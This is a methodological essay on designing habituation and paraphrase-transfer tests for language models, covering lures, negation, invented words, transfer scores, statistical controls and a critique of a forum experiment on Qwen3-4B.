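Zuberbühler (2000), in *Causal cognition in a non-human primate*, used guinea fowl alarm calls as something closer to a lure. Crested guinea fowl live in the Taï forest and call loudly at leopards. Helmeted guinea fowl have similar alarm calls but live in savannah, so the monkeys had presumably never learned what those calls signal. Thirteen groups heard the crested species' alarm and responded much as other groups did to a leopard's growls. Ten groups heard the helmeted species' alarm and called reliably less.

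Similar sounds can therefore affect Diana monkeys differently, but these trials had no prime, so they didn't test transfer. The helmeted call would also have made a poor lure, because a lure has to evoke a strong response on its own. Otherwise, a weak response after the prime might have nothing to do with the prime.

### Balancing the words

Lures tend to resemble the prime much more closely than paraphrases do. A writer can reverse an instruction by changing one or two words, but restating it usually means replacing most of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured this difference as

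overlap = distinct tokens in both texts ÷ distinct tokens in either text

Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and complete restatements about 0.06.

Frias audited software that decides whether two texts agree by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. The first test compared reversals worded much like the original with restatements worded differently. In 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, every reversal was rated more similar to the original than every restatement. Frias then balanced the materials by writing four variants of each original, with close and distant wordings of both the same decision and the opposite one. At equal word overlap, the same encoders ranked the agreeing text higher in 44 to 82 percent of comparisons, where chance is 50. The exact figures are uncertain because each cell had only ten pairs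 per task and one person labelled them, but the choice of pairs alone had made a mixed result look hopeless.

A habituation test can balance its words in the same way. These four sentences all relate to "The lawyer sued the doctor":

| | Same event | Roles reversed | Overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old content words** | The doctor was sued by the lawyer | The lawyer was sued by the doctor | 0.67 |
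| **New content words** | The attorney took the physician to court | The physician took the attorney to court | 0.11 |

The two sentences in each row contain the same words, so a difference in the network's response to them cannot come from which words they share with the original. In the top row, the reversed sentence also keeps the original order of "lawyer", "sued" and "doctor", which should favor a response that follows form. The bottom right sentence tests for transfer that comes from concept induction heads alone.

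Even if an experimenter has only distant paraphrases and close lures, a weaker response to the paraphrase than to the lure is strong evidence that the network's representations follow meaning, because the lure shares more words with the original. The opposite result doesn't show that the network ignores meaning, since the wording may have had the larger effect.

### Lures made by swapping words

The best-known source of lures is PAWS, a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) labelled each word or phrase in a sentence by type and had a program swap items of the same type. They kept the new sentence only if a language model gave it a log-probability no more than 3 below that of the original. Only about 3 percent of the source sentences yielded a usable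 pair.

Swapping words doesn't guarantee a new meaning. Human raters judged that 88 percent of the swapped Wikipedia sentences had changed in meaning, but only 67 percent of the swapped questions from the website Quora. PAWS also contains pairs that keep both the words and the meaning, such as "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" with the date moved to the front. It therefore covers both columns of the top row but provides no paraphrases in new words. (It has been public since 2019, so a current model may have met it in training. New sentences are safer.)

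Text models have more trouble when two objects in a sentence trade places than when one object is replaced with another. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, collected 4,757 image captions, each with a paraphrase and a lure, which is a similarly worded caption with a different meaning. For "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake", the lure has the child holding the cupcake and looking at the spoon. A model passed if its embeddings placed the two equivalent captions closer to each other than either was to the lure, which would happen a third of the time by chance. When the lure replaced one object with another, the best model passed 97 percent of the time. When two objects traded places, no model passed more than 47 percent of the time, and one small model passed only 16 percent of the time, well below chance. People passed 97 percent of the time on these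 swaps.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, applied the same criterion to every layer of newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Errors due to shared words occurred throughout the network and were most common in the middle layers. Models trained specifically to compare sentences made almost no errors when the lure named a different person, but still struggled when it changed an attribute or a relation. A lure that only replaces a name is therefore too easy. (These comparisons show which lures are hard, but they are not habituation tests.)

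The result for the middle layers seems to contradict *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026), which found that paraphrases were most alike in the middle layers of DeepSeek-V3, a very large model. But the study compared each paraphrase with about 2,000 other sentences, none of them written as a lure for it. A layer's representations can easily separate a sentence about rules from one about stars and still fail to separate two sentences about the same people. The choice of model may also matter, since the study found that similarity dipped partway through Gemma 3. Still, a test without lures could easily overstate how well the middle layers capture meaning.

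### Negation

Adding "not" is an easy way to reverse a sentence's meaning, but it also makes the sentence longer, and the word itself might bring the response back. Four sentences can separate the effect of "not" from the effect of the change in meaning. If the prime is "The shop is open", "The shop is not closed" adds "not" and keeps the meaning, while "The shop is not open" adds "not" and changes the meaning. "The shop is closed" changes the meaning without "not".

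Models often handle negation badly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that when a question was negated, recent models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases. Asked what is *not* the capital of Spain, a model might still answer "Madrid". Habituation that transfers to a negated sentence could therefore show how the model handles negation but be weak evidence of how it handles meaning in general.

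A model may also represent a negation internally even when its output doesn't reflect it. According to *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), open-weight models complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird", but they favour that answer less strongly than they do without the negation. Disabling certain attention modules largely restored the right preference. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that in models that match text with images, the word "not" shifted the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31 percent of the embedding's size, but the matching scores reflected this shift poorly. If a negated lure leaves surprisal low, the experimenter should therefore check the activations before concluding that the model missed the negation.

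The lures should also include small edits other than negation, because a set that relies on negation alone could miss a model's worst confusions. Frias tested a deployed program meant to flag rewrites that had drifted from the original instruction. It flagged none of 56 altered instructions. Its similarity scores were least reliable when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed, and more reliable for negation.

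### Words with two senses

An ambiguous word can change meaning while its form stays exactly the same. For example, the prime could be "She kept her savings at the bank", and the experimenter could then measure the response at "bank" in "He moored the boat at the bank" or "He opened an account at the bank". The context has to come before the ambiguous word because most language models process text from left to right. In "The bank was muddy", the activations at "bank" cannot reflect "muddy".

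Sentences that use a word in different senses also differ in context. *Light or Full Verb?* (2026) compares sentences that use the same verb in a full sense, as in "make a cake", and in a "light" sense that leaves most of the meaning to the noun, as in "make a decision". In most models, the activations for the nouns fell into two clear groups, even though the verb and the sentence template were the same. But the nouns after full verbs were also more concrete, so differences between the nouns themselves may explain part of the separation.

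Zuberbühler used guinea fowl alarms to change the likely meaning of a call without changing its sound. Crested guinea fowl usually flee silently from people but may call loudly if chased, so their alarm could be caused by a person or a leopard. Zuberbühler played the same alarm to groups of monkeys five minutes after either human speech or leopard growls. The 15 groups that had heard speech called less at the alarm than the 12 that had heard growls, as if they took a person to be the cause. Another 14 groups still called at leopard growls after hearing speech, so speech did not quieten the monkeys in general. An experimenter can do the same with text by keeping an ambiguous sentence ("We met at the bank") and changing only an earlier sentence that settles which bank it was.

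### Paraphrases and translations

The bottom left cell should ideally hold a paraphrase that shares no content words with the original. Dumpala and colleagues set a strict standard, counting two sentences as equivalent only if each follows from the other. "The attorney took the physician to court" arguably fails it, because the "doctor" in the original sentence could be a doctor of philosophy. Small mismatches like this will bring back some of the response even if the network follows meaning perfectly.

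*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) has a useful checklist of paraphrase types, such as changing from active to passive, rewording a negation, or using an opposite word and rearranging the sentence. The last type works well for building balanced sets. "Ann sold the car to Ben" means the same as "Ben bought the car from Ann", while "Ben sold the car to Ann" and "Ann bought the car from Ben" describe the reverse. All four sentences share the same nouns. For paraphrases with less in common, *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) describes a dataset designed to collect paraphrases with as little word overlap as possible.

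The unrelated sentence in the bottom right cell should have the same grammar as the paraphrase, because the priming experiments showed that repeating a grammatical construction lowers surprisal even when the words change. Acevedo and colleagues call sentences that share a sequence of word classes "syntax twins", such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

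Translating a sentence, especially into another script, can remove all shared spelling. Serbian is an unusually clean case because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. "Advokat je tužio lekara" and "Адвокат је тужио лекара" are the same sentence, "The lawyer sued the doctor", but a language model's tokenizer turns them into different tokens.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared 30 sentences and their paraphrases in both scripts, using sparse autoencoders to list the features that each sentence activated in five Gemma models. The score is the number of features that two sentences share, divided by the number that either activates:

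| Pair | Average overlap of features |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, other script | 0.58 |
| Paraphrase, other script | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentence, other script | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentence, English and Serbian | 0.19 |

The 0.58 is less impressive than it looks, because changing the script keeps every word and its position. A model that had learned only which Cyrillic spelling goes with which Latin one could score well without representing the sentence's meaning. The paraphrase in the other script is a better test of meaning, but Karne's materials include no lure, such as "Лекар је тужио адвоката", in which the doctor sues the lawyer.

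The last two rows show why the unrelated sentence should be in the same language and script as the translation. Unrelated sentences shared more features when both were in Serbian than when one was in Serbian and the other in English, so a change of language alone can make a probe look new.

### From text to pictures and sounds

The closest parallel to playing an alarm call and then a growl is to give a model a sentence and then a picture or a recording. An audio-language model might be given either "A leopard is growling nearby" or a sentence about an eagle as the prime, and then either leopard growls or eagle shrieks as the probe. This is the same design as the Campbell's monkey experiment. The prime and the probe share no letters or tokens, and the sound of a growl has little to do with the spelling of "leopard".

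*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) gives reason to expect some transfer. It presents evidence that equivalent inputs in different languages have similar representations in a model's intermediate layers. It describes similar behaviour in LLaVA, which accepts images, and SALMONN, which accepts sound.

Such models usually predict only text, so a picture has no surprisal, and the experimenter has to measure activations while the model processes it. The experimenter can avoid this by showing the picture first and measuring surprisal on the caption.

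SugarCrepe++, a caption dataset from Dumpala and colleagues, already has pictures with two correct captions and a lure. The picture of the child with the spoon can follow either correct caption or the lure. The lure is needed because a picture and a caption can include the same objects but differ in everything else. Without it, transfer from the caption to the picture might show only that the model connects the word "spoon" with pictures of spoons. In the 2024 tests, when the lure swapped two objects, the best model for matching images with text ranked both correct captions above the lure in only 55 percent of cases, while people always did.

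### Related words are not enough

"Doctor" and "nurse" often appear together, so reading one makes the other easier to predict, even though replacing a doctor with a nurse changes a sentence's meaning. "The attorney took the physician to court" could also be easier to predict for this reason, because "attorney" and "court" are likely words in any text that has just mentioned a lawyer and a lawsuit.

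One remedy is to choose words so that association and sameness of meaning come apart:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Often in the same text** | lawyer, attorney | doctor, nurse |
| **Seldom in the same text** | zucchini, courgette | doctor, glacier |

American recipes use "zucchini" and British recipes use "courgette" for the same vegetable, so few texts contain both words except to explain the difference. "Zucchini" and "eggplant" mean different things but appear together in many recipes. If habituation transfers more from "zucchini" to "courgette" than to "eggplant", direct association between the words is unlikely to be the cause. The experimenter should check such choices by counting how often the words occur together in a large collection of text.

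This doesn't remove indirect association. "Zucchini" and "courgette" both appear near words like "onions" and "olive oil", and a network could learn to treat them alike for that reason. One could reply that language models learn meanings from such shared contexts. But "eggplant" appears in those contexts too, so an experimenter who wants to claim that the network distinguishes meaning from relatedness still needs the comparison with "eggplant".

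Reversing the roles is a better control when testing whole sentences. "The attorney took the physician to court" and "The physician took the attorney to court" contain the same words, and so the same associations between individual words. If the network responds less strongly to the sentence that matches the prime, its representations must also reflect how the words combine.

### Invented words

The experimenter can go further and use words that the model has never met. The prompt might begin "A florp is a lawyer. A trenk is a doctor", and continue with the prime "The florp sued the trenk". The probe is "The lawyer sued the doctor". Nothing in training linked "florp" with lawyers. (Well-known nonsense words are a bad choice. "Wug", for instance, appears throughout the literature on how children learn language.)

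The main advantage is that the experimenter can swap the definitions. In half of the prompts a florp is a doctor and a trenk is a lawyer, so the same prime describes the doctor suing. The swap leaves every token in the prime and the probe unchanged and changes only how the two relate in meaning. This is the most exact version of the top right cell's problem that text allows. The experimenter should also vary which definition comes first, so that "lawyer" and "doctor" are each the more recent word equally often.

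The definition is itself a confound because it puts "florp" beside "lawyer", which replaces the old associations with a new one. An attention head could copy "lawyer" from the definition whenever "florp" appears. If it did this for both invented words, the prime would become an exact copy of the probe. Definitions that avoid the target word ("A florp represents clients in court") make copying harder. A further control could mention lawyers without saying that a florp is one, as in "A florp is afraid of lawyers".

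The words "lawyer" and "doctor" in the definitions also make the probe easier to predict before the prime appears, which leaves less room for suppression. A model may split "florp" into several tokens or connect it with real words that look similar. If there is no transfer, the experimenter should ask the model what a florp is, because it may not have used the definition. A positive result applies to meanings the model assembled from the prompt, which may work differently from those it learned in training.

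### Matching the sentences

The simplest way to match the probes is to use only one, as in the priming experiments. Sameness of meaning works in both directions, so the experimenter can put "The lawyer sued the doctor" last every time and use the four kinds of sentence as primes. The primes can still differ, and five properties are worth checking:

- *Length.* Count tokens with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because two sentences with six words each may have quite different numbers of tokens. Karne kept the counts comparable between the two scripts.
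- *Frequency.* Using every sentence as a prime in one set and as a probe in another helps to cancel out the effect of rare words.
- *Word overlap.* Calculate it for every pair, since intuition is unreliable. Frias's first handmade materials were supposed to be balanced, but the average overlap was 0.72 in one group and 0.52 in the other.
- *Predictability.* Discard sets in which one prime has a much higher surprisal than the rest. The PAWS filter is a good start but works in one direction only, because it rejects swapped sentences that are less probable than the original and keeps those that are more probable.
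- *Plausibility.* Choose events that could happen either way round. Reversing "The dog bit the postman" produces an odd event as well as a new one, and the oddity alone could bring the response back.

Existing datasets rarely meet all these conditions. *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders* (2022) compares several and finds that paraphrases share more words than non-paraphrases in both a Microsoft collection of news sentences and a Twitter collection. A network that only counted shared words would do well on both. In PAWS, paraphrases and non-paraphrases have similar word overlap.

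### Checking that people accept the paraphrases

The usual software tools for deciding which sentences mean the same thing have the weakness that the test is meant to detect. One of the encoders in Frias's audit gave a similarity of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum, to two instructions that differed only in whether to "withhold" or "administer" a study drug. Rizwan and colleagues found that BERTScore, a standard measure that compares texts by their activations, rated a misleading text with similar wording at least as highly as the real summary of a document in 64 percent of cases.

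People should therefore make the final judgment. For PAWS, five raters judged each pair yes or no, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least four agreed. Dumpala and colleagues had a language model write the paraphrases and check its own work, then had two experts correct the remaining errors. For a habituation test, raters could judge whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, and whether the second implies the first. Mixing the lures in with the paraphrases shows whether the raters are reading carefully.

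Ratings on a scale give more information than yes or no. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote 108 sentences in six groups, each built from a similar set of words, and changed who did what to whom. Online, 502 people rated the similarity in meaning of pairs of sentences from 1 to 7. For pairs within a group, two random halves of the ratings agreed very closely (a reliability of 0.95). Similarity scores from five transformers' embeddings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the human ratings, and the embeddings tended to rate pairs with swapped roles as too similar. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for ratings directly, the correlation was 0.84. (GPT-4 was not one of the five, so the difference may come partly from the model and not only from the method.)

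The human ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.48 for pairs within a group, which included swapped roles and milder changes, and 0.07 for pairs from different groups. People evidently regard sentences about the same participants as somewhat related. A network that represented meaning exactly as people do might therefore respond somewhat less to the lure "The doctor sued the lawyer" than to the unrelated sentence about the gardener and the roses, so some suppression after a lure doesn't prove that the network follows form.

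## Scoring the result and ruling out other explanations

A paraphrase nearly always brings back some of the response, so the experimenter has to decide how much suppression counts as transfer. The obvious baseline is the suppression that an exact repeat causes. Sinclair and colleagues similarly used the priming effect between identical sentences as a ceiling, and none of their pairs that shared only some words reached it.

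### The transfer score

Suppose the probe is always "The lawyer sued the doctor" and only the prime changes. The transfer score of a changed prime is

transfer score = (*U* − *C*) ÷ (*U* − *E*)

where *U* is the response to the probe after an unrelated prime, *C* is the response after the changed prime and *E* is the response after an exact repeat. A score of 0 means that the changed prime weakened the response no more than an unrelated sentence did, and a score of 1 means that it weakened the response as much as an exact repeat. If the response is stronger than after an unrelated prime, the score is negative. The formula also works for neurons whose activity rises with repetition, because both differences change sign.

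The score for a paraphrase measures transfer by meaning, and the score for a surface lure measures transfer by form. Here are two layers with invented numbers:

| | Unrelated | Exact repeat | Paraphrase | Surface lure | Meaning score | Form score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer A** | 10.0 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Layer B** | 10.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

For layer A, the meaning score is (10.0 − 6.4) ÷ (10.0 − 4.0) = 0.60, so the paraphrase produced more than half of the full suppression despite sharing almost no words with the original sentence. The lure, which describes a different event, produced even more, so layer A responds more to wording than to meaning. Even the 0.60 might come from the topic, because the paraphrase and the original are both about a lawsuit. An experimenter who had tested only the paraphrase would probably have concluded that layer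 A follows meaning. Layer B shows the pattern expected if the response followed meaning.

To find out which changed prime had the larger effect, the experimenter can subtract the response after the paraphrase from the response after the lure, without dividing. This difference, which is usable even when the score isn't, is −1.2 for layer A and 4.5 for layer B.

The baseline should be an unrelated prime rather than no text, because any preceding sentence may change the response. In a hand-checked sample in *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026), three models completed more sentences with the prepositional construction ("threw the ball to the dog") after a prime that used it than after no text. The effect was weaker when compared with a prime that used neither this construction nor its alternative ("threw the dog the ball"), and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple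 tests.

### When the score is undefined or unstable

If an exact repeat has no effect, *U* − *E* is zero and the score is undefined. If the effect is small, the score is unstable. For example, if *U* is 10.0, *C* is 9.9 and *E* is 9.8, the score is 0.5. If *E* were 9.95 instead, the score would be 2.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends averaging the numerator and the denominator over all items before dividing. The common alternative is to calculate a ratio for each item and average the ratios, but a single item with a tiny denominator can then dominate the result. For example, if one item has a numerator of 3 and a denominator of 6, and another has 1 and 0.1, their ratios are 0.5 and 10, which average 5.25. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator gives 0.66. In Franz's simulations, averaging the individual ratios could give biased results, and in some cases the confidence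 intervals were adequate with a small sample but became less accurate with a larger one.

The score also needs a confidence interval. Fieller's method, which Franz recommends, tries out every possible score *T* and keeps those for which the average of

(*U* − *C*) − *T* × (*U* − *E*)

is not reliably different from zero. If the suppression from exact repetition is itself not reliably different from zero, the interval has no limits, which correctly reflects how little the data say about the score. In one published dataset where the denominator was only just significant, Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while the other methods Franz tried gave limits below 10.

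When the standard error of the average denominator is less than a third of that average, an ordinary bootstrap is good enough. It recalculates the score on thousands of random resamples of the items and takes the range that contains 95 percent of the results. With fewer than about 15 items, this range will be slightly too narrow.

### Position in the text and general decline

A transformer's activations depend partly on how far into the text a token is. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split activations into an overall average, a part that depends only on position, a part that depends only on which text the token is in, and a remainder. The size of the position part, relative to the activations with the overall average subtracted, was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2, averaged over layers.

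A longer prime moves the probe to a later position, which is another reason to match the primes for length. To test whether position affects a particular measure, the experimenter can add a few neutral tokens before the unrelated prime and see whether the response to the probe changes.

The distance between the repeated material and the point of measurement also affects the result. Wang repeated a noun and measured its probability either immediately afterwards or at the end of a new sentence, "The word I keep thinking about is". Immediately after the copies, which Wang tested in three models, the probability rose with more copies and then levelled off. At the end of the new sentence, it usually rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, it was 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after 30. The gap between prime and probe therefore has to be the same in every condition, and a score measured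 with one gap may not hold for another.

The unrelated condition also shows whether responses generally weaken as a text gets longer, provided its texts contain as many sentences as the run of repeats. If the response is weaker after five different unrelated sentences than after one, that is a sign of a general decline.

Returning to the original sentence provides another check, and this is the only part of the test that measures dishabituation in the strict sense. The experimenter can compare the final response in two texts:

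- lawyer, lawyer, lawyer, lawyer, gardener, **lawyer**
- lawyer, gardener, lawyer, lawyer, lawyer, **lawyer**

Here "lawyer" stands for the sentence about the lawsuit and "gardener" for the one about the roses. Both texts contain the same five sentences before the last one, so neither length nor the number of copies can explain a difference in the final response. If that response is stronger in the first text, the interruption partly restored it, which a general decline would not do.

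The rise might still be due to distance, because the nearest copy is further away in the first text. To check this, the experimenter can make two versions of the first text, one beginning with three copies of the gardener sentence and the other with three copies of another unrelated sentence. The interruption is then equally long in both versions but new only in the second. A larger rise when it is new would resemble strict dishabituation in animals. The lack of any rise wouldn't mean the test had failed, because attention can still reach the earlier copies.

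### Leftover words and topic

The paraphrase "The attorney took the physician to court" shares only "the" with the probe, but even this overlap can matter. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), one repeated token is enough to start a cycle in which each repetition makes the next more likely.

Comparing surprisal word by word can help show whether a shared word caused the effect. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* reports that a shared word strengthened priming only at that word's own position in the probe. So if the paraphrase lowers surprisal at "the" but not at "sued" or "doctor", the shared word is probably responsible. The experimenter can leave "the" out of the score or use a prime with no words in common, such as "An attorney took a physician to court". This comparison is less useful for activations, because attention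 carries the effect of a shared word into later tokens.

Topic is harder to remove. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a strict way to remove it from tests of grammar. Its core set of 15,000 pairs allows no shared words, not even function words, and excludes pairs with related meanings, using a published set of word associations collected from people. A test of meaning can't exclude related words, because a good replacement, such as "attorney" for "lawyer", has to be related to the original.

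In Wang's experiments, related words alone made a noun at least ten times as probable as an unrelated word did, without any sentence about it. When 30 related words replaced the 30 copies of the noun, its average probability in the later sentence was between 0.012 and 0.031, depending on the model. After 30 copies of the unrelated word "table", it was below 0.001. The related words also raised the combined probability of the noun's synonyms to at least 0.10, so the effect extended to the whole subject.

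Measures that average activations over a whole sentence are especially at risk of being confounded by topic. Song and Zhong found that the part of the activations that depends on the text forms clusters by topic. The average cosine similarity in GPT-2 was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters, where 1 means the same direction.

The control is a paraphrase with the roles reversed, "The physician took the attorney to court". If it scores as high as the correct paraphrase, topic or word association is enough to explain the transfer.

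### Expectation that the pattern will continue

After five copies of a sentence, a model can predict a sixth from the pattern alone. Brain researchers have studied the effect of this kind of expectation by varying how often stimuli repeat, typically comparing blocks with 75 percent repetitions to blocks with 25 percent. The results have been mixed. In *When does repetition suppression depend on repetition probability?*, Kovács and Vogels (2014) found that when the proportion mattered, it was more often because surprising changes produced a stronger response than because expected repetitions produced a weaker one. They suggested adding a neutral condition, with repetition and change equally likely, to distinguish the two effects.

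This distinction affects the transfer score. If a text has led the model to predict repetition, the probe is unexpected after an unrelated prime. That raises *U* and exaggerates the suppression, even if *E* hasn't changed.

Repetition suppression can also occur when people expect a different stimulus. In *Unsuppressible Repetition Suppression and exemplar-specific Expectation Suppression in the Fusiform Face Area*, participants saw pairs of faces in which a particular new face was three times as likely to come second as a repeat of the first. Their brain responses showed that they had learned to expect the new face, but a repeated face still evoked a weaker response than the first face in two face-sensitive areas.

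A similar experiment on a network could begin each text with eight pairs of sentences on other subjects, followed by the prime and probe. The second sentence would repeat the first in six, four or two of the pairs. If the suppression comes from predicting a repetition, it should shrink, and perhaps disappear, as repetitions become less common. A network that has just processed eight paraphrased pairs may also predict another paraphrase, so each item in the main test should have its own text.

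### Suppression inherited from an earlier layer

If a paraphrase weakens layer 12's response, it will often weaken layer 30's too, even if the prime has no other effect on layer 30. Larsson and Harrison (2015), in *Spatial specificity and inheritance of adaptation in human visual cortex*, found a way to trace such inherited suppression in the brain. Neurons in V1 respond to smaller parts of the visual field than neurons in later visual areas do, so suppression that starts in V1 should disappear after a smaller shift in the stimulus's position than suppression that starts later.

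People saw an array of patterned patches for four seconds and then a probe for one second. The probe's patches were in the same places or shifted by up to about four-fifths of a patch's width. In most later areas, shifting the patches had an effect that did not differ detectably from its effect in V1, which suggests that the suppression began in V1. Only MT, an area that responds to motion, showed significantly broader suppression, and only with moving dots.

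If a late layer has the same scores for paraphrases, lures and reversed paraphrases as an earlier one, the simplest explanation is that it inherited the effect from the earlier layer. Blocking attention from the probe to the prime only in the later layers tests this more directly, because any suppression that remains must have entered through the earlier layers. The experimenter can then look for the first layer at which the paraphrase weakens the response more than the lure does.

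### A measure at its floor

Surprisal can't fall below zero. If a probe has a surprisal of 0.1 bits whether it follows an exact repeat, a paraphrase or a lure, both transfer scores are 1, but only because surprisal is too close to zero to reveal a difference.

Repetition has less room to lower the information content of text that is already predictable. *Construction Repetition Reduces Information Rate in Dialogue* (2022) reports that repeating an expression lowered an utterance's information content less if the expression had already appeared in that utterance. Items also approach the minimum at different rates. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), sentences that started out more probable reached higher probabilities after repetition.

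If another exact repeat no longer lowers the response, that is a sign of a floor, and using one prime instead of five, or a less predictable probe, should separate the conditions again. The score also becomes unstable if surprisal is already close to zero after the *unrelated* prime, because exact repetition can then lower it only slightly.

### Many items, many layers

A network with fixed weights and no randomness in its calculations gives the same response every time it processes the same text, so running one set of four primes a hundred times yields one observation. Fischer and colleagues give an equivalent rule for animals, in which testing one individual 20 times with each of two stimuli gives a sample size of one.

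When a network is tested, the sample is the set of items, each with its own probe, exact repeat, paraphrase, lure and unrelated prime. Two hundred varied items can support a conclusion about how the tested model handles similar sentences. A conclusion about language models in general also requires testing several models. Items built on the same template, such as "The X sued the Y", are not independent, so the bootstrap should resample whole templates.

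Treating curves for the same word as independent can make weak evidence look strong. Wang analysed 16,230 curves, each showing how one word's probability changed with repetition in one model and one sentence frame, but the curves covered only 261 words. Differences between abstract and concrete words were no longer significant after an adjustment for each word's appearing in many curves.

Testing many layers can also produce false positives. If a model has 40 layers and the experimenter tests each at the 5 percent level, two will pass on average even if there is no effect in any layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of places tested, the analysis found significant activity in the salmon's brain. The 2025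 paper repeats the exercise with a BERT model with random weights. Activations in several layers appeared to correlate with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so that each of 40 layers has to pass at 0.00125. This is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring layers give similar results. A better method for the comparison between paraphrases and lures is a permutation test:

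1. In each item, swap the labels "paraphrase" and "lure" at random, making the same swap for every layer.
2. Find the layer with the largest average difference in favour of the paraphrase, and record that difference.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Accept a layer's real difference only if it exceeds 95 percent of the recorded ones.

This doesn't rule out real effects that have nothing to do with training. A network with random weights also converts identical tokens into identical vectors, and its attention mixes the prime into the probe, so an exact repeat or a lure could change its response more than an unrelated sentence does. The experimenter should run the whole test on networks with the same architecture but random weights. Twenty of them are enough for a test at the 5 percent level, because a trained network that scores higher than all 20 has a *p*-value of 1 in 21, or 0.048.

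### When habituation does not transfer

A low meaning score is much weaker evidence than a high one. The network may represent the shared meaning somewhere the experimenter didn't measure, or at a different token. For example, "sued" indicates a lawsuit at the third word, but "took the physician to court" indicates it only at the end. The network may also represent the meaning without it affecting the response being measured, as when surprisal depends mostly on the exact wording.

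When Feucht and colleagues disabled Llama 2's token heads, the model switched from copying to paraphrasing. It could already use the meaning, but its normal output didn't show that it could.

The experimenter should report the confidence interval, not just "no transfer". A score of 0.1 with an interval from −0.05 to 0.25 rules out strong transfer for that measure and those items, while the same score with an interval from −0.5 to 0.7 rules out very little. It also helps to test a smaller change in wording, such as turning the sentence into the passive. If even that restores the full response, the measure may be too sensitive to wording to test meaning.

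The table below gives the strongest conclusion each pattern supports, assuming the controls for position, decline, expectation and floors found no problem. "High" and "low" are relative, and the intervals should show that the scores differ. Each conclusion applies only to the response and the kinds of sentence tested, and the effect may have begun in an earlier layer.

| Paraphrase | Surface lure | Reversed paraphrase | Strongest conclusion |
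|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The response follows the meaning of the sentence more than its wording |
| High | High | High | The response may follow only the topic or related words |
| High | High | Low | Either similar wording or the same meaning can weaken the response |
| Partial | Higher | Same as paraphrase | The response follows wording, and topic could explain the rest (layer A might fit here) |
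| Low | High | Low | The response follows wording; the network may still represent meaning elsewhere |
| Low | Low | Low | The response needs a nearly exact match; the network may still represent meaning elsewhere |
| Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Exact repetition did not weaken the response, so the test says nothing about transfer |

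## What tests on language models have found

Only one researcher seems to have set out to measure habituation in a language model and then change the wording. That experiment, described in a forum post, has serious flaws. Research on memory and priming provides much more evidence, but it was designed to answer other questions and usually lacks a comparison needed to test for meaning.

### Habituation to "dog"

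The forum experiment used Qwen3-4B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. The experimenter repeated "The dog barks every night" 20 times in one text and recorded the size of the feed-forward network's output at every "dog". A second text had two unrelated sentences between copies, such as "Books contain written words" and "Trees have green leaves". A third alternated the original sentence with 12 paraphrases, such as "Each night the dog barks". The table shows how much the output at "dog" changed over each text, with an asterisk marking no statistically reliable trend.

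| Layer | Exact repeats only | Unrelated sentences in between | Paraphrases in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −42.6% | −34.2% | −24.9% |
| 10 | −42.6% | −2.8%* | −22.5% |
| 20 | −16.4% | +12.9%* | −9.1% |
| 30 | −35.3% | −34.2% | −0.2%* |
| 34 | +9.9%* | +7.6%* | +36.5%* |
| 35 | +44.7% | +77.7% | +29.3%* |

Paraphrases caused about half as much decline as exact repetition at layers 10 and 20, and none at layer 30. The experimenter concluded that layers 10 and 20 habituate to meaning, while layer 30 habituates only to exact wording. The increase at layer 35, next to the output, is consistent with Hiraoka and Inui's finding that repetition neurons are mostly in models' last layers.

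The conclusion about meaning doesn't follow, mainly because the experimenter measured at the word "dog", which every paraphrase contains. A layer that responded only to how often "dog" had appeared would also show a decline. The third text also repeated the original sentence before every paraphrase, so it contained 12 exact copies. No text included a sentence that kept most of the words but changed the meaning, such as "The dog sleeps every night".

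Another problem is that activations measured at "dog" can reflect earlier sentences but not the meaning of the current one. When Qwen3-4B reaches "dog" in "The dog barks every night", it has not yet processed "barks every night". Measuring at the end of each sentence would avoid this.

At layer 10, the decline nearly disappeared when unrelated sentences came between the copies, but half of it remained when paraphrases did. This could mean that the layer responds to repeated meaning, but the paraphrases also repeated "dog" and usually some form of "bark" and "night", and they separated the copies by one sentence instead of two. At layers 2 and 30, the decline was larger with unrelated sentences in between than with paraphrases, which is hard to explain if those layers respond to repeated meaning.

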